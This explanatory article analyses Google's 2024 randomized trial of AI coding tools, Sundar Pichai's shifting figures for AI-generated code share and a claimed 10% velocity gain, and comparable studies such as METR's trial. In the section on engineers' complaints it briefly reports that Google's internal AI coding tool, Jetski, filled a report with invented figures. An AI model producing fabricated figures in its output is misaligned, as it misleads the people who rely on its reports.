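# Google's AI coding trial and its leaders' claims about engineering velocity

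## Google's 2024 trial: what was tested and what it found

AI coding tools write or change computer code for developers. Most run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and code and use them to predict what comes next. Google builds such tools for its own engineers, and several of its figures on their effect have been widely quoted since 2024. In a randomized controlled trial in summer 2024, 96 Google engineers did the same coding task, half with AI features and half without, and the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. Since October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put the share of new code that AI generates at over 25%, then about 30%, and later 75%. He has put the resulting gain in "engineering velocity" at about 10%.

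### Three different quantities

AI-generated share is the percentage of new code a company attributes to AI, and it depends on what the company counts. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, put it at 50% in June 2024. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by those characters plus the ones engineers typed by hand, excluding copied and pasted text. This share doesn't measure time. An engineer who accepts a long suggestion and then spends ten minutes checking it has raised the share but may well have lost time.

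The 2024 trial measured time on task, which is the time a developer spends finishing a defined piece of work. Engineering velocity is Google's name for how fast its whole engineering organisation gets work done, including review, testing, meetings and deciding what to build. If coding filled a third of an engineer's week, a 21% cut in coding time would free 7% of the week, and the organisation would gain that much only if all the other work kept pace.

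The measures can diverge even for a single tool. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared about 36,000 Google developers who adopted a feature for editing code by written instruction during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. The adopters submitted 17.5% more changelists (Google's unit of proposed code change) a month, but their active coding time per changelist did not change significantly. Conclusions about the tool therefore depend on the measure used, a problem that extends to other research on AI coding assistants. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity in that research, while a single study typically uses five.

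That comparison of adopters with non-adopters is also open to a selection effect, because developers who take up a new tool early may differ from the rest in ways that affect their output, such as being in a busy coding phase of a project. A randomized controlled trial avoids this by using chance to decide who gets the treatment. The groups should then differ only by luck, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment if it is larger than luck would readily produce.

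### The tools and the task

In mid-2024, AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few words or lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them. At Google, engineers accepted 37% of the completions they saw, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk. Coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps, had only begun to look feasible, so the trial's results describe what one company's 2024 tools did.

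*How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial and was published at the International Conference on Software Engineering. The trial was open only to full-time Google software engineers, from level 3 (early career) to level 7 (just below the first executive grade). All participants completed training in the AI features before the researchers randomly assigned 48 to work with AI and 48 to work without it, so the training itself could not cause a difference between the groups.

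The AI group had three features:

- AI Code Completion proposes the next stretch of code at the cursor.
- Smart Paste adjusts code that a developer has just pasted so that it fits its new surroundings, for instance by renaming a variable.
- Natural Language to Code takes a written instruction and turns it into code.

Some of the features in the trial were already part of daily work. Forte and Revaj reported in June 2024, in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code*, that Smart Paste was on by default in Google's most used code editor and that engineers accepted its changes in 6.9% of all pastes. So some engineers in the comparison group were probably working without a tool they were used to. If losing a familiar tool slows people down more than never having had it, the trial would slightly overstate the gain from introducing these features for the first time.

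The participants had to build a logging service, which records data about events, in C++ on Google's internal infrastructure. This meant editing ten files and 474 lines of code, according to Engineering Enablement's newsletter summary, *How much does AI impact development speed?*. The code was unfamiliar to them, but 62% named C++ among their three most-used languages. They rated their own expertise in data logging at an average of 1.3 on a scale from 0 (learner) to 3 (expert). The task was finished when the code passed a set of tests, and the researchers measured the time from activity logs rather than relying on participants' memory.

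Giving everyone the same task avoids a problem with counting changelists or lines of code. AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces, which raises those counts even if they get no more done.

### The result and its uncertainty

Of the 96 participants, 93 finished, 47 with AI and 46 without. The AI group took 96 minutes on average, and the comparison group took 114. That is a −16% change in time (time with AI divided by time without it, minus one), a measure that allows comparison with other trials.

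Individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and a few very slow participants can skew an average. Paradis and colleagues therefore ran their main test on the logarithm of time, where going from 30 minutes to 60 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. The difference on this scale was statistically significant (p = .038). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The average logarithm was 4.3 with AI and 4.6 without, which correspond to about 74 and 99 minutes, or 26% less time with AI.

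The paper makes two errors here, neither of which affects its conclusions. It assigns the 4.6 to the AI group and the 4.3 to the comparison group, which would make the AI group slower. The average times, the negative correlation between AI and time, and every regression indicate that the AI group was faster, so the labels were almost certainly swapped. The paper also gives 60.3 minutes as the "standard error" of the overall mean, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With 96 people and that much spread, the standard error would be about 6 minutes, so 60.3 looks like the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual times.

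The headline figure of 21% comes from a later step. The researchers fitted regressions, which estimate the effect of AI while holding other factors constant. The best-fitting one controlled for daily coding hours, seniority and how often a person already used AI tools. It gave AI a coefficient of −0.24 on log time. To turn such a coefficient into a percentage one undoes the logarithm:

1 − exp(−0.24) = 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, or 21% less time.

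The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data at the usual statistical standard, runs from −0.51 to 0.03. Paradis and colleagues print these limits beside the 21% without converting them, so a reader could easily mistake them for percentages. Converted as the 21% was, they run from 40% less time to 3% more. Because the range includes zero, the estimate is not statistically significant (p = .086).

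| Analysis | Coefficient on log time | Change in time with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes, 96 against 114 | – | −16% | – |
| Log time, no controls | about −0.30 | about −26% | .038 |
| Controls for C++ use and logging expertise | −0.30 | −26% | below .05 |
| All controls | −0.25 | −22% | below .10 |
| Controls for coding hours, seniority and AI use | −0.24 | −21% | .086 |

In the abstract, the authors write that AI "significantly shortened" the time and give about 21% as their best estimate, adding that the interval is large. Both statements are correct, but the significant result comes from the analysis without controls, while the 21% estimate comes from the analysis with controls, which missed significance. Retellings can easily lose this distinction. Engineering Enablement, for example, reported a "21% speed boost" and mentioned the wide interval, but not that the interval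 includes no effect.

"Speed boost" is confusing in a second way, because taking 21% less time means working about 27% faster. Someone who finishes in 79% of the time works at 1/0.79 = 1.27 times the rate. The gap between the two figures widens as effects grow, so a 50% cut in time is a 100% increase in speed. Loose usage is common. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they also use "speedup" to mean a change in time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a trial by the research organisation METR.

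The controls lower the estimate from 26% to 21% because the AI group happened to have more heavy coders. In the AI group, 44% of people coded five or more hours a day, against 28% of the comparison group. Heavy coders were faster at the task with or without AI. Their coefficient is −0.38, or about 32% less time. The extra 16 percentage points of heavy coders would therefore have reduced the AI group's log time by about 0.06 (0.16 × 0.38) even without AI. Subtracting this from the original reduction of 0.30 (26%) leaves 0.24 (21%).

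The lower estimate is the better one to quote because the groups in this trial had a known imbalance in a factor that matters a good deal for speed. This holds even though the imbalance could be due to chance (p = .104) and randomization makes the estimate without controls unbiased on average over many trials. The standard error is 0.14 in all three regressions, so the result loses significance because the estimate is smaller. Even the best-fitting regression explains less than a tenth of the variation in people's times, which is why 96 participants were too few to settle whether AI saved time. The data most plausibly reflect a moderate saving, but it remains possible that there was none.

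### Who gains

Paradis and colleagues had predicted that AI would help engineers more if they coded more hours a day, were more senior, or already used AI tools often. They tested whether AI's effect varied with each of these three factors and found no significant interaction for any of them.

Daily coding hours came closest to showing a pattern. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that AI saved 13% of the time for people who code less than five hours a day and 35% for those who code more. But the interaction term is −0.29 with a standard error just as large, and only about 35 people in the trial were heavy coders. The authors call the hypothesis "partially supported" because the regression as a whole was significant, but that shows only that its factors together predict time, which could be true even if AI helped everyone equally. The abstract calls this an "interesting effect" without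 mentioning how uncertain it is.

The evidence is even weaker for seniority (p = .706), and it is also weak for frequency of AI use (p = .235). In their discussion, the authors suggest that senior developers may gain more, perhaps because AI cannot yet make up for missing skill on a complex task. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the seniority result does not support it, and the authors also say that such questions need larger samples.

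### Limits, and two earlier benchmarks

The researchers were evaluating their own company's tools, and they acknowledge the risk of bias. They could not recruit outsiders, who have no access to Google's internal software, and intellectual property concerns made it hard to have an outside firm run the study. All participants worked at a single, unusually selective employer. The researchers planned the task to take no more than three hours (the slowest participant took four and a half), whereas real work often has no obvious or definitive solution. They also did not examine code quality. Passing the tests shows that the code worked, but not how easily colleagues could review it or maintain it a year later.

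METR's researchers class the task as artificial. Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google, whose paper shares two authors with the trial, similarly cite the trial among lab studies whose tasks are "very limited in representing an actual developer's work week".

Paradis and colleagues compare their estimate with two others. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without. That is 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed, although both papers describe it as roughly a 56% gain in speed.

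Paradis and colleagues think the gap most likely arises because Peng and colleagues tested freelancers with a wide range of skill, while Google tested its own engineers. The tasks surely matter too. The freelancers built a toy server from a template, which is close to an ideal case for code suggestion. They also earned more for working faster, from as little as $20 for taking over two and a half hours to as much as $160 for finishing within half an hour. The two results disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because Peng and colleagues' interval runs from 21% to 89% less time and overlaps with Google's.

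The other benchmark comes from ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests, the equivalent of Google's changelists. *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same pooled figure.

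The 26% and 21% figures match on a common scale, because completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each. The match deserves little weight, however. It assumes that AI changed neither the size of a pull request nor the hours spent coding, and the pooled 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so it is compatible with anything from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. When Cui and colleagues included a second Accenture experiment, which the company had abandoned after layoffs, the pooled estimate fell to 21% more pull requests.

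The two benchmarks provide weak evidence against Google's conjecture about seniority. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, but the result fell just short of significance (p = .063). At Microsoft, junior developers completed 40% more pull requests with Copilot and senior developers 7% more, but that difference was not significant either (p = .13). Peng and colleagues did find significantly larger savings among people who code more hours a day (p = .017), which makes Google's weak evidence of the same pattern slightly more credible than its own data alone would.

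*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a result like Google's might generalize. It pooled 14 studies of developer productivity and expressed each effect in standard deviations. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source averages did not differ significantly from zero. Google's trial had company engineers use company tools in a laboratory setting, and the effect from its test on log time works out to roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

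## How much of Google's new code is AI-generated

Google executives first gave a figure for the AI-generated share on the third-quarter earnings call of 29 October 2024, when Pichai (2024) said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted". McKenna (2024), covering the call for *Fortune*, noted that critics had accused technology companies of using such calls to promote their AI spending without showing any tangible effect on productivity or savings. Pichai's figure was partly an answer to that criticism.

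| Date | Speaker and occasion | Share | What the speaker described |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, earnings call | More than 25% | New code that AI generates and engineers review and accept |
| April 2025 | Pichai, earnings call | "Well over 30%" | Checked-in code that involves accepted AI suggestions |
| June 2025 | Pichai, podcast interview | About 30% | Code that uses AI-generated suggestions |
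| Late 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief | "Nearly half" | AI-generated code |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Google Cloud Next | 75%, up from 50% the previous fall | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |

The June 2025 figure comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) lists the April and late 2025 figures that preceded the 75% figure. Pichai announced the 75% figure on 22 April 2026 at a conference for Google's cloud customers.

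The descriptions in the last column are not equivalent. Code that AI "generates" should mean text that a model produced. Code that "involves" or "uses" suggestions could include much more, since a 200-line change with one accepted suggestion might count in full. Pichai may have been speaking loosely in 2025. His June figure was slightly lower than his April figure, which suggests that he was recalling a round number. In the same June interview, he said the more important measure was the gain in engineering velocity, which he put at about 10%.

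### How a company can calculate the share

Google gave no definition with any of these figures. The closest is Chandra and Tabachnyk's formula, which counts accepted and typed characters but not pasted ones. Accepted characters still count even if the engineer later deletes them.

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that in one day a developer types 3,000 characters of code, accepts 3,000 from AI suggestions and pastes 4,000 from elsewhere in the codebase. The developer then deletes 1,000 of the accepted characters and submits the remaining code in four changelists, three of which contain some accepted AI text.

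| What the company counts | Calculation | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted characters out of accepted and typed | 3,000 / 6,000 | 50% |
| Accepted characters out of all characters added | 3,000 / 10,000 | 30% |
| AI characters that remain in the submitted code | 2,000 / 9,000 | 22% |
| Changelists that contain any AI text | 3 / 4 | 75% |

The first two rows differ only in the denominator. All four rows are defensible ways to describe the same day, and they cover nearly the whole range of figures Google has announced since 2024.

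This probably explains why Pichai's figure of just over a quarter was so much lower than the 50% Chandra and Tabachnyk had reported less than five months earlier. Engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI over one summer, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Pasted text could account for the whole gap, but only if about half of all new code was pasted. At 50%, engineers accept as many characters from AI as they type, so adding pasted text to the denominator lowers the share to 25% only when there is as much pasted text as accepted and typed text combined.

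Other differences could have contributed. Pichai spoke of all new code at Google, which would include code from engineers who use editors without these features and code that older, non-AI tools generate. Google may also count only the AI text that remains in submitted code. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's published statements how much each difference matters.

It is also unclear whether the 25% figure from 2024 and the 75% figure from 2026 were calculated the same way. Chandra and Tabachnyk's formula suits code completion, where accepted and typed characters are in the same file. It works less well for coding agents. An engineer who asks an agent for a change types an instruction in English and perhaps no code, so the formula gives a share close to 100% for that change, however long the engineer then spends checking it. A company that moves from completion to agents has good reason to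 revise its formula, but Google has not said whether it did.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year. But Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers wrote equal amounts of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in about 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75).

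EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's figure beside a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. The survey's 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code on average in 2025. The closeness of this average to Google's 50% for that autumn tells us little, because the survey relies on people's own estimates and "assisted" is a broader category than "generated".

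### From share to productivity

Even a well-defined share would not show how much code a company produces. At a share of 25%, AI writes about 33 lines for every 100 that people write, and at 75% it writes 300. If Google's engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, the company's total output of new code would have tripled (from 133 lines to 400). If the total had stayed the same, engineers would be writing a third as much by hand as before (25 lines in every 100 instead of 75). Pichai's figures are consistent with both cases and everything in between.

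The share also doesn't show how much time AI saves. With code completion, each accepted suggestion directly saves a few seconds of typing, but engineers have to read rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones. At the 37% acceptance rate that Chandra and Tabachnyk reported, an engineer sees about 2.7 suggestions for each one accepted. If reading a suggestion takes five seconds, the engineer spends about 13.5 seconds reading for each one accepted. Someone who types 200 characters a minute could type 45 characters in that time, so suggestions shorter than that would take more time than they save but still raise the share.

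The five seconds and the typing speed are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out that a good suggestion can save an engineer from having to look something up or work it out, which is probably worth more than the saved typing. A character count misses this benefit too, because a one-line solution to a hard problem counts for less than 20 lines of routine code.

The work Pichai describes as "reviewed and accepted" also takes time. Software companies commonly have a second engineer review a change before it goes in, whether a person or AI wrote it. With AI, the engineer who submits the change must also first read and understand code they did not write. The more code an agent produces, the more of the working day this takes.

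*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly adds broken code. But colleagues had twice as many pull requests to review, and if the share reverted held steady, the number of reverted changes doubled too.

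The firm's order also makes the result hard to interpret. If managers judged output by pull requests, developers could have met part of the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The doubling would then reflect the target as well as the tools. Google's share of AI-generated code could also rise for a similar reason, because engineers who know their managers want more of it can give an agent work they would have done just as quickly themselves.

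Some Google engineers appear to doubt the company's AI coding tools. In June 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that a number of them disagreed with management about how useful the tools were in practice, according to a Chinese summary, 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026). These complaints cannot show how common the view is, but they show that a high share of AI-generated code need not mean that engineers are satisfied with the tools.

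A better test of productivity is whether more finished software is released. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, there was about 2.2 times as much coding activity per release (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Each release might contain more than before, in which case a count of releases would understate the gain. Users would probably notice this, but downloads did not rise to match. Downloads are an imperfect check, since people have limited time for new software however good it is. Still, the most natural reading is that writing code was only one of the things holding back releases, and that the rest of the work sped up much less. The volume of code can even rise while the work slows down, as in METR's trial, where developers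 wrote more lines with AI but took longer.

### What the figure does track

The share of new code written by AI is still reasonable evidence of adoption, because engineers at a large company would be unlikely to let AI write most of their new code if the results were usually unusable. The rise from about a quarter to three quarters in 18 months is also too large to be only a matter of wording, unless Google drastically changed its method. The share also matters to anyone concerned with software security or how engineers learn their trade, whether or not AI saves time.

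The kind of AI tool also changed over the period these figures cover. When he announced the 75%, Pichai described Google's way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers directing AI systems that carry out whole tasks. The 75% alone doesn't show this change, because code completion had already reached 50% under Chandra and Tabachnyk's formula. But if Pichai's measure is stricter, as its lower starting point suggests, it would have been hard to reach 75% with completion alone.

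Pichai supported the claim with the example of a complex code migration, in which a company moves existing code to a new system or standard. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that agents and engineers working together completed it six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. That is about 83% less time, compared with the 21% estimate from the 2024 trial. However, Google chose the example, and migrations often suit agents well because they consist of many similar edits that existing tests can check. Semafor called the timescales "pretty impossible to fact-check".

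By October 2026 Pichai had stopped defending the percentage. When Alex Kantrowitz, host of the *Big Technology Podcast*, asked him to update the 25% figure, he replied that the number was now "like meaningless", because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply". Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes the exchange and reports that Google now follows newer measures. Pichai's reason is fair, since a measure close to its maximum can no longer distinguish a good year from a bad one. But "influenced" is the loosest word he has used for AI's role, and would cover code that an engineer typed by hand after asking a model for advice, so his answer does not put the share at 100%.

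Pichai gave a figure for rollbacks, which are changes that engineers reverse after they have gone into the codebase, instead of the share of new code that is AI-generated. He said rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, and he took this as a sign that people were writing better code and doing so more productively. *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that internal "code sales" rose by 30%. Google does not sell its internal code, so this is probably a mishearing of "CLs", the company's abbreviation for changelists.

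If so, the two numbers would be more informative than the old percentage, because one tracks volume and the other tracks whether the code works. However, Dominguez writes that rollbacks fell, while 龙 writes that the rollback rate fell. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while changelists rose by 30%, the rate fell by almost half (0.67 / 1.3 = 0.51). If instead the rate fell by a third, the number of rollbacks fell by only about 13% (1.3 × 0.67 = 0.87).

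Four weeks is a short period for either claim. Some faults take months to surface, and changes from the final week had only days to fail. Pichai also compared the periods before and after a launch, without a control group of engineers who didn't have the new model, so other changes at Google that month could have affected the result. A rollback total also doesn't count code that works but is hard to maintain, which engineers tend to keep or rewrite later.

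## The claim of a 10% gain in engineering velocity

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Fridman asked Pichai how worried programmers should be about losing their jobs to AI. Pichai called engineering velocity "the most important metric" and estimated that AI had raised it by 10% across Google. He said that velocity is hard to measure, but that Google tries to do so rigorously.

Fridman replied that he felt about five times as productive in his own programming and imagined that Google's gain would soon be larger. Pichai said 10% was already "a massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. He said Google planned to hire more engineers the following year because AI was expanding what they could build. He expected the next big gain to come from coding agents.

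Jen Fitzpatrick, the senior vice president for Google's core systems, repeated the figure two months later in *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (2025). She wrote of an "estimated 10% increase in engineering velocity" and credited AI's help with the whole development process, including code review, testing and migrations. She said this saved time that engineers could spend on other priorities.

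Her wording suggests that the 10% describes capacity, meaning the working time that AI frees up. More capacity does not necessarily mean faster delivery. If an engineer saves four hours in a 40-hour week but the finished changes wait longer for a reviewer, users may not get them any sooner.

### What Pichai and Fitzpatrick left out

Neither of them gave a baseline. "Now at 10%" could be relative to how Google's engineers would have worked in 2025 without AI, or to how they worked in some earlier year. The second comparison would also include the effects of changes unrelated to AI, such as faster build systems or a more experienced workforce. The size of the gain also depends on which AI tools count. Code completion was already common at Google in 2024, so a gain measured from before completion arrived should be larger than one measured from 2024.

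Google's leaders also didn't describe a comparison group, which is probably the most serious gap. With tens of thousands of engineers, chance would barely move an average, but a selection effect does not shrink as the number of people grows, so Google could report a narrow margin of error and still be wrong.

The study by Tabachnyk and colleagues shows how easily such a comparison could produce a figure near 10%. If the AI editing feature caused all of its adopters' 17.5% lead in changelists, and two thirds of Google's developers adopted it, the same share as in the study, the company's total would rise by about 12% (0.67 × 17.5%). This method would count early adopters' other advantages as an effect of AI, though Google may have calculated its 10% quite differently.

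If the estimate relies on engineers' own sense of the time they saved, it has a different weakness, because developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Code that an engineer accepts quickly may also need debugging months later, and neither Pichai nor Fitzpatrick said whether Google subtracts that time from the time saved.

### How 21% on one task could become 10% across a company

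The 2024 trial's estimate of 21% less time is consistent with a 10% gain for the company, because only part of an engineer's week resembles the trial task. The following calculation illustrates this but is not Google's method.

Let c be the share of the week that goes on work like the trial task. AI saves 21% of that share, so the work that used to fill a week now takes 1 − 0.21c of a week. If engineers spend the freed time on the same mix of work as before, their capacity rises by

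1/(1 − 0.21c) − 1.

The gain is about 9% when c is 0.40 and 10% when c is 0.43. In a 40-hour week, a share of 0.43 means about 17 hours of such work, of which AI saves 3.6. What used to take 40 hours then takes 36.4, so an engineer can do 40/36.4, or 1.10, times as much in a week.

A 43% share is about 3.4 hours of an eight-hour day. That is believable for the engineers in the trial, since about 36% of them coded for five hours a day or more. The share may still be too high, because the trial task was to build something small in unfamiliar code, and a lot of everyday coding isn't like that.

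The formula also assumes that every engineer uses the tools. If only some do, and users and non-users would otherwise do the same amount of work, the company's gain is the individual gain multiplied by the share of users.

| Share of the week like the trial task | All engineers use AI | Three quarters do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 43% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
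| 80% | 20.2% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

If only half of the engineers used AI, they would have to spend about 80% of their week on such work for the company to gain 10%, which is hard to believe. Gulf News' *Sundar Pichai to Google teams* reported 50% weekly use that summer for Cider, an internal coding assistant launched in May 2025. But engineers also had other AI tools, so the share using at least one was probably higher.

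Savings outside coding would make a 10% gain easier to reach. Suppose work like the trial task fills only 30% of the week, so that AI saves 6.3% of the week there. If AI also cut the time for everything else by 4%, the total saving would be 9.1% of the week, enough for a 10% gain in capacity. AI could also create work, which would reduce the gain. If work like the trial task filled 43% of the week, the gain would be 10%, but it would drop to 7.6% if code review had filled a tenth of the week and grew by a fifth.

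The trial's uncertainty matters more than any of these adjustments. If c is 0.43 and every engineer uses AI, the trial's 95% confidence interval (from 40% less time to 3% more) implies anything from a 21% gain for the company to a 1% loss. The trial is about as consistent with a company-wide gain of 2% or 18% as with one of 10%, so it does little to confirm Pichai's number.

### Much larger gains on single projects

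Pichai's examples from 2026 describe much larger gains, but they concern individual projects. He said one code migration went six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. According to IT Brief UK, the comparison was with engineers working alone.

That baseline has to be an estimate unless Google did the same migration twice. It is also an odd choice for the spring of 2025, when Google's engineers were already using AI suggestions widely. Comparing against how they actually worked at the time would probably give a smaller multiple.

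In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July, Pichai (2026) said a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to deliver a project eight times faster, in three months instead of two years. The team was using AI models to refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does. The claim compares a forecast of three months with a planned two years. Both are calendar times, which a team can shorten by adding people or running more agents at once, so the example doesn't show how many hours of engineers' work AI saved.

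Gains of this size on some projects are compatible with a modest average. If migrations took up 5% of engineering time and all went six times faster, the company would save 4.2% of its time and its capacity would rise by 4.3%. Even if AI reduced coding time to nothing, engineers who used to spend 43% of their week on it would gain at most 75% in capacity from that change alone (1/0.57 − 1). A sixfold gain is possible on a project that is almost entirely coding, but achieving it across an engineer's whole week would also require cutting the time spent on design, review and meetings.

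Pichai gave no company-wide velocity figure in his July remarks. The 30% rise he reported in October, if it refers to changelists, covers the whole company but counts code changes over a few weeks. It doesn't show that the 10% gain tripled.

### Complaints from Google's engineers

In June 2026, 404 Media reported on engineers' doubts about Google's AI tools, describing dozens of memes from an internal message board and quoting several unnamed employees. One meme, with more than 160 upvotes, contrasts an engineer cheerfully generating "massive changes" with the grim colleague who has to review them. Another, with more than 400, shows a report that Google's internal AI coding tool, Jetski, had filled with invented figures.

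Such material may overstate the frustration, because people make memes about what annoys them, and employees who talk to reporters are often unhappy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Gulf News, and 400 upvotes equal about 0.2% of that number. That percentage doesn't show how many employees agree with the meme, since many will never have seen it.

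The interviews are more useful because they describe how faster coding could fail to speed up the company as a whole. One employee told 404 Media that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to testing, build times and human review. He said many colleagues had concluded that Google's infrastructure and engineering culture were built to be stable and "intentionally slow". He added that he could easily have AI generate 100 individual tasks, but finishing the job still needed people and took as long as ever. If his experience were typical, an estimate of time saved on coding would overstate what Google gained.

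The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", by which he meant claiming that a project would have taken much longer without AI. Pichai's migration example relies on this kind of comparison. One anonymous account is a good reason to ask how Google arrived at that figure, but it doesn't show that anyone inflated it. The spokesperson replied that Google encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and refines them in response, but did not address the claim about inflated metrics.

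### Delivery speed and stability outside Google

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme within Google Cloud, has studied whether AI-assisted changes reach users faster and work when they arrive, across the software industry. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world, conducted between 13 June and 21 July 2025, at about the time Pichai gave his 10%. The results can't confirm a figure for Google, but they test whether gains in individual productivity lead to better delivery.

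DORA measures throughput by how long a change takes to go live, how often a team deploys software and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In its 2025 survey, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. The effects were small, at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

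Google Cloud attributes the instability to teams making more changes with AI, which lets more faults through when automated testing is weak or feedback is slow. Teams with tightly coupled systems see little or no benefit from AI. In a trial at Adidas, described in the foreword to DORA's report, teams that could work independently and get fast feedback gained 20% to 30% in output, while teams tied to a central business system gained little or nothing. A company-wide average of 10% could likewise combine large gains in some teams with little or no gain in others.

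Instability can also offset much of a gain in throughput. A hypothetical team makes 100 deployments a month, 10 of which are repairs. If AI raises the total to 110 but the share of repairs rises to 15%, the team makes 93.5 non-repair deployments, up from 90. Throughput rises by 10%, but useful output rises by only about 4%.

DORA's method leaves room for doubt about cause and effect. The researchers compared people at a single point in time, and their measure of AI adoption combines reliance on AI, frequency of use and trust in its output. People may come to trust AI more because their software ships smoothly, which would explain part of the link between adoption and throughput. More than 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but this is self-reported, and over 40% chose only "slightly".

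The timing of the measurement also matters. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a May 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. The report describes a drop in productivity for the first one to three months after adoption, followed by a rise. A company that measured productivity during those months would underestimate its eventual gain. One that kept replacing its tools might spend much of the year with reduced productivity.

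DORA will run no 2026 survey to show whether the pattern has changed. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that the team wants to work faster than a yearly cycle allows and to rely more on interviews and observation. Circei, whose company sells software for measuring engineering work, warns readers to discount what vendors like him say about the gap this leaves. In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode that runs largely unsupervised, so DORA's latest estimates of throughput and instability mostly describe chat assistants and code completion.

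## METR's trials and how they compare with Google's figures

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized controlled trial from February to June 2025. It ended in the month that Pichai put Google's gain in engineering velocity at 10%. Becker and colleagues wanted to test AI on real work by people who know their code well, so they recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

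The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

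Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed AI had cut it by 20%.

The raw averages differ by more, with tasks taking 34% longer when AI was allowed. But those tasks were slightly bigger (developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others), so Becker and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for the forecast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% from METR's public data and also estimated a 24% increase in total hours. The two figures differ mainly because times varied more with AI, and a few very slow tasks add a lot to the total without much changing the time for a typical task.

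Lijo also recalculated the interval with a method designed for small groups of participants. The new interval runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, so it barely includes zero. METR's slowdown is therefore a borderline result, like Google's saving.

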